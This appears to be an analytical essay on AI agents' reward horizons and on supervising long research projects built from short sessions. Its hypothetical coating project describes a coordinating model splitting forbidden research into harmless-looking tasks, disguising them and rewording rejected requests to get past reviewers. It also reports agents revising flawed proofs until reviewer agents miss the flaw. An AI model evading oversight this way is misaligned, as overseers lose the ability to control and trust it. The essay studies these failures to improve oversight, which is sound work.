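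Training on distant goals can make an agent worse at reaching near ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, studied simulated control tasks such as moving blocks. The agents learned from recordings, treating a state reached later in the recording as if it had been the goal. The further ahead that state was, the worse the trained agents were at reaching goals only a few steps away. Performance fell sharply for agents that learned by imitation and less for those that used reinforcement learning.

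The researchers attribute this to distant goals carrying less information about what to do now. An agent can move three blocks into the same final arrangement in up to six orders, so the arrangement gives little indication of which block to move first. They got better results by using a policy trained only on near goals as a teacher for one that had to reach distant goals. This is an example of training on short tasks helping with long ones, but it may not carry over to research agents, because the agents in the study are not language models and a distant goal is not the same as a late reward.

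### Longer rewards, or short training that carries over?

Longer tasks do not by themselves show that companies have lengthened their reward horizons. If a task takes a person three eight-hour days, an agent working five times as fast finishes it in under five hours. A developer could therefore train on the whole task, with one score at the end, and still have a reward horizon shorter than a working day. The tasks that OpenAI's "research intern" handles could all be of this kind. Shah guesses that companies train on trajectories of a week or a month at most, which would allow for much longer tasks.

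The pace of model development also makes very long episodes unlikely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. If each run started after the previous one finished, the later two were too short for a 90-day episode, and a month-long episode would have allowed one or two updates. This evidence is circumstantial, because the runs may have overlapped and Anthropic could have reused trajectories from earlier models. But a company that produces a new model every month or two has a strong reason to prefer training signals that arrive within hours.

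Most likely, developers train mainly on episodes of minutes to hours, some of the resulting skill carries over to longer work, and people supply much of the remaining skill that work needs. When an OpenAI researcher looks at a month of results and drops a line of work, those results affect the project through the researcher's judgement and don't have to enter any agent's reward. If this is right, companies can keep reward horizons short partly because people still do the job that companies want to automate. To replace those people, agents would have to learn long-run judgement from short training, or developers would have to train them with rewards that arrive late.

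It could also be wrong, because neither company has published the figures that would settle it. The data that Anthropic showed METR included measures of its reinforcement learning and of the computing power it uses for training in each area. METR reports that Anthropic said its redactions to the published assessment were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That would presumably include a developer's recipe for training on long tasks.

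OpenAI has argued that the law should require companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Its September report covers spending on agents, the number of experiments, success rates and how often people intervene. It does not disclose the longest delay between an action and a result that can still affect the action's training score, how many updates the company has made with delays that long, or whether the reward for one session ever depends on what a later session achieves. Without this information, outsiders who see tasks getting longer cannot tell whether training also rewards actions for results that come later.

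## Building a long project out of short episodes

A developer who wants months of research from an agent trained on short tasks can run the project as a chain of short sessions. Someone writes a plan, an agent carries out one task from it and leaves notes on the result, and a new session uses the notes to start the next task. Whether this keeps the reward horizon short depends on how much of the chain each training score covers.

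### Plans, notes and sessions

Chains of this kind already exist. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes guiding Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation using only text prompts. The project produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. According to Harvard Agentic Science's *Links*, the work took 102 tasks over 270 sessions. Claude did each task in a separate session, and a tree of text files held the information later sessions needed.

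In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) gave the agent more freedom. He had Claude spend a few days writing a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. A plan file, which Claude could edit as it worked, set the aim of matching an established program to within 0.1%. A progress file served as lab notes and recorded failed approaches so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them. Claude also saved its code after each meaningful piece of work and tested it against the established program. Mishra-Sharma checked in occasionally, sometimes on his phone.

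*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for mathematicians that divides the work among several agents. The user first discusses the problem with a project coordinator and approves a research question and goals. The coordinator then starts a workstream for each goal, and each workstream can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. The agents share files and message each other. A workstream counts as complete only when all its reviewer agents approve its report. If it can't satisfy them, the system alerts the user. In one project, a reviewer agent found a flaw in a proof, and the mathematician M. Lackenby read the criticism and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The corrected proof settled an open problem in group theory.

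### An aim stored in a file

An agent working on one session in such a chain doesn't have to care how the project ends. In Mishra-Sharma's example, the agent in a new session is told to read the progress file and "pick up the next task". An agent that wants only to do that task well still moves a six-month project forward, because the long-term aim is recorded in the files. Carlsmith suggests that an AI that plans ahead but cares only about its immediate reward may be best thought of as "a succession of distinct agents".

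The files can also carry an aim that nobody chose. Suppose an agent in session 40 notes that a forbidden approach looks promising and lists three follow-up tests. The agent in session 41 finds three sensible tasks and cannot tell whether a person agreed to them. An agent that can edit the plan can also change the aim itself, on purpose or by accident. AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a talk about Anthropic's methods, reports that the team stored its list of planned features in a structured data format because models were less likely to overwrite it, though they still could.

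Restrictions can disappear from the notes in the same way. If an agent rewrites the notes each session and has a 99% chance of keeping a restriction each time, the restriction has only a 27% chance of surviving 130 sessions. A developer can avoid this by putting the restriction in a file that agents cannot edit and loading it at the start of every session, which also keeps the rule from fading.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

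In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could get the benefits of very powerful AI from many systems that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. He calls these systems services, and people can combine them to do larger tasks.

Like a short episode, an objective limited in time, space and scope gives no credit for distant or much later effects. If the objective also penalises resource use, stronger optimisation should remove activity that does not help with the task. Drexler compares this to a race car, which engineers have optimised so thoroughly for racing that it cannot carry a load of passengers.

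Drexler also thinks people can keep making strategic decisions without falling behind. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and in strategy there is usually time for people to choose between them. He expects speed to favour direct AI control in areas such as missile defence and high-frequency trading, but a six-month research plan can wait an afternoon for a person to decide.

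One of Drexler's examples is medical research. The AI researcher Nate Soares had worried that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole task to one system. Biomedical research is already divided into separate jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money and reviewing proposals, and the law requires people to oversee parts of it. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes how such a project might run. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out tasks within set budgets, and everyone revises the plan based on the results.

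In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo objects that many complex tasks do not divide easily. While writing the essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he does not see how separate services could share that impression. Mishra-Sharma met a milder version of this problem with the cosmology program. Many agents can work on a compiler in parallel, as they did when Claude built one for Anthropic over roughly 2,000 sessions. In the cosmology program, a small error in one part shifts everything after it, so he thought a single agent working in sequence would suit it better. Its main outputs came within 1% of the established program's, but it was not accurate enough for every use. Work that is hard to divide among agents can therefore run as a chain of sessions, at least when the agent has something reliable to test its work against.

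Ngo also expects people to drop out of the process for the sake of efficiency. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. Removing the person may require few changes from a developer, as the AI co-mathematician shows. To test it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Zheng and colleagues skipped the opening conversation, gave the system "solve the problem" as its only goal and imposed a 48-hour limit. Working alone, the system solved 48% of the problems, compared with 19% for the underlying model, although it also used more computation. They made this version only for benchmarks and think people should normally take part.

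Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo thinks an AI trained to do this would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guesses that Drexler would divide this job into bounded services too, and that they would then disagree about how well the divided version could compete. Drexler warns that linked services might together begin to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build.

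### One project, three arrangements

Suppose a company gives its research system six months to develop a water-repellent coating for outdoor clothing. Fluorinated compounds are the most promising option, but the company forbids work on them because they last a very long time in the environment. Assume this work would take six weeks to start helping and would then speed up progress by 50%. The project is divided into tasks that each last a week.

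| Arrangement | Who chooses the next task | What training scores | Reward horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person-led chain | A chemist | Each task separately | One week, plus any delay in grading |
| Model-led chain | A coordinating model | Each task separately | One week, plus any delay in grading |
| Project-scored chain | Usually a coordinating model | The final coating | Up to six months, plus any delay in grading |

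An agent's degree of autonomy does not determine its reward horizon. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, distinguishes five levels, from full human control to high agent autonomy. A developer could run two projects at the same level, training one project's agents with rewards for weekly results and the other's with a reward for the final coating.

Schwartz's calculation comes close to a person-led chain, since he directed the model himself and, as Duraisamy (2026) points out, did not set up an autonomous pipeline. In the coating project, a chemist assigns each week's task and training scores only that week's work. The agent has no incentive to steer her towards fluorinated compounds, because the benefit would only show up weeks later, in the scores of other tasks. But it does have an incentive to use a forbidden database that would improve this week's report.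 If she also rewards it for how promising its suggested next step looks, as in MONA, the agent gains from making a forbidden step look good.

Carlsmith thinks a chain like this could achieve goals that the person could not achieve alone. In his example, a user asks an AI for a legal and ethical plan to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, and then for further steps as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the user can recognise good steps that they could not have thought of themselves, the plan may succeed even though the AI has no long-term goal.

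He lists several reasons for doubt. The steps in the most important projects may be too hard for people to check. Developers may fail to create an AI that has only short-term goals, or it may be easy to turn into a dangerous long-term planner. It may also lose out to AI trained directly on long-term goals. But he expects that much useful safety research, such as running short experiments and finding bugs, does not need long-term goals. To check the steps in the coating project, the chemist has to recognise forbidden ones as well as good ones.

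A short reward horizon protects much less against forbidden research when a coordinating model assigns the work. In the detour model, an agent earned nothing while it did forbidden research, because the score measured progress on its assigned task. Here the forbidden research can be the assigned task. An agent that writes a good survey of fluorinated coatings gets full marks, just as it would for a survey of wax coatings. Agents can therefore spend six weeks on forbidden work without losing reward, and training on single tasks gives the coordinator no reason to choose or avoid that line of research.

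The coordinator's choice then depends on its instructions, knowledge and habits. If the plan calls for the most water-repellent coating possible, a model that knows enough chemistry may settle on fluorinated compounds, even though training never rewarded it for a project's outcome. Carlsmith suggests that developers may use trained models to build agents that pursue long-term goals, without training the agents on whether they reach those goals. He thinks such agents could still behave somewhat like schemers, although they would not meet his definition. Zheng and colleagues built the AI co-mathematician this way, using standard models with no custom training.

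If training scores a chain of sessions by the quality of the final coating, the whole project is one episode, however many sessions it contains. An agent that keeps to permitted compounds makes 26 weeks of progress. An agent that spends six weeks on fluorinated compounds and then works 1.5 times as fast for the remaining 20 makes 30 weeks' worth, so training reinforces the choices that led to the extra progress.

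A developer might try to limit this by scoring the coordinator alone on the final coating and the other agents on their own tasks. The other agents would keep their one-week horizon, but the coordinator, which chooses the line of research, would have a six-month horizon. This arrangement worries Ngo. Real projects would allow only two successive updates a year. A simulation that compressed the project into one day would allow many more, but it would shorten the detour in the same proportion.

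### Harmless tasks that add up

The forbidden line in the coating project might consist of six tasks, each lasting a week:

1. Survey what makes surfaces repel water.
2. Write a program that predicts how droplets sit on a surface.
3. Run it on 400 chemical groups from a public database.
4. Find suppliers for the ten best.
5. Compare ways of attaching them to fabric.
6. Design a washing test.

All six would also make sense in a project on permitted coatings. The agent that writes the droplet program cannot tell what the coordinator will use it for. The agent that looks for suppliers might notice that nearly all ten groups contain fluorine, but this would matter only if there were a rule against fluorine. In the AI co-mathematician, a workstream receives the approved question, its own goal and any further instructions the project coordinator chooses to give. If a company's system worked the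 same way, a restriction missing from both the question and the goal would reach the agent only if the coordinator passed it on.

Reviewer agents may not help either. Those in the AI co-mathematician check style, references, code and logic, and all six reports could pass because they are correct. The coordinator sees the whole pattern, but in a model-led chain it also created the pattern. In a project-scored chain, training gives it an incentive to make the tasks sound harmless if that keeps the project going.

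In the person-led chain, the chemist is well placed to notice because she chose the tasks and can recognise the compounds by name. A supervisor from another field might not notice. Mishra-Sharma, who lacked the expertise to write his program himself, reports that Claude spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. If the chemist accepts the agent's suggestions every Monday, the agent is in effect choosing the tasks.

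Drexler proposes looking at the pattern of subtasks, which can indicate what a system is working on even if nobody understands how it does each one. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so using services for making neurotoxins could trigger a warning. In the coating project, the company's purchasing office might be the first to see such a pattern in the orders.

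The evidence is weaker when permitted and forbidden work use similar tools, but it can accumulate. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 1% suspicion that the project is pursuing fluorinated compounds, and each of the six tasks is twice as likely to appear in a project that is pursuing them as in one that isn't. One task raises the suspicion only to 2%, which nobody would act on. All six together raise it to 39%, which is enough to justify asking questions. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent evidence, but several of them could have the same innocent explanation, such as the team using fluorinated compounds only for comparison.

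### The arithmetic of review

Six months contain 26 weeks, 130 working days and 1,040 working hours. Shorter tasks give the agent less time between checks but require many more checks.

| Task length | Checks in six months | Total review time at 30 minutes per check | Time per check if the reviewer has one hour a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 26 | 13 hours | 60 minutes |
| One day | 130 | 65 hours | 12 minutes |
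| One hour | 1,040 | 520 hours | 1.5 minutes |

If each check takes half an hour, a full-time reviewer would need 13 weeks to check every hour-long task. An agent working around the clock would require about 4,400 checks, and three working in parallel would require about 13,000.

Schwartz's project gives a rough idea of how much time close supervision takes. *The Vibe Physics Human Moat*, a commentary on his account, puts his time at 50 to 60 hours, or 11 to 13 minutes per session. At that rate, 1,040 sessions would take 190 to 230 hours of human time. But Schwartz's time covered directing the work as well as checking it, and he is an expert in the field.

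Shorter tasks also produce more false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 1% of permitted tasks will raise about one false alarm every four projects if tasks last a week, but about ten per project if they last an hour. After nine false alarms, the reviewer may let the next suspicious task through.

The reviewer could check a random sample instead. If the six forbidden weeks consist of 240 hour-long tasks out of 1,040, a sample of 20 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them, but the reviewer would still have to recognise it. An hour spent correcting a droplet program reveals less about the purpose of the work than a week's report on the best coatings, so shorter tasks can make each check less informative. A reviewer with one hour a week might do better to check a few tasks at random and spend the rest of the time reading the plan.

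### What a reviewer needs to see

To catch a forbidden line of research, a reviewer needs a specific restriction. A list of forbidden compounds and the kinds of work the restriction covers leaves little room for argument, unlike "avoid environmentally harmful chemicals." The reviewer also needs the current plan, its earlier versions and a record of who made each change. If the goal was "find a fluorine-free coating" in January and is "find the best coating" in March, that change matters more than anything in that week's report.

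For each task, the reviewer should be able to see who proposed it, which goal it serves and what the agent did, including its searches, files, code and orders. An agent's own summary can leave out the part that matters. Similarly, the AI co-mathematician's reports have margin notes that trace mathematical claims to a paper, a file or a suggestion from the user. The reviewer also needs the results and notes that the agent passes on. The coordinator might spread the six tasks across three workstreams, so the reviewer needs a list of every other workstream too, including abandoned ones.

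Permission requests solve only part of this problem. Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for scientists, asks for the user's permission for actions such as running code or connecting to an outside computer, and lets the user review and edit the notes that Claude keeps between sessions. A user could refuse permission when an agent tries to connect to a forbidden database. But a user could also reasonably approve every action in the coating project without seeing what the actions would produce together, which is why OpenAI added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories.

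The check also has to happen before the next task starts, and the reviewer needs the authority to stop that task. If the reviewer rejects the supplier search, the coordinator may keep rewording the request until it is approved. Zheng and colleagues report a related problem in which agents that cannot fix a flawed argument sometimes revise it until the reviewer agents no longer detect the flaw. They call this relatively rare, but people can also find such arguments hard to untangle. A reviewer who sees the earlier rejections can judge each new version by what the coordinator has been trying to do, not just by its wording.
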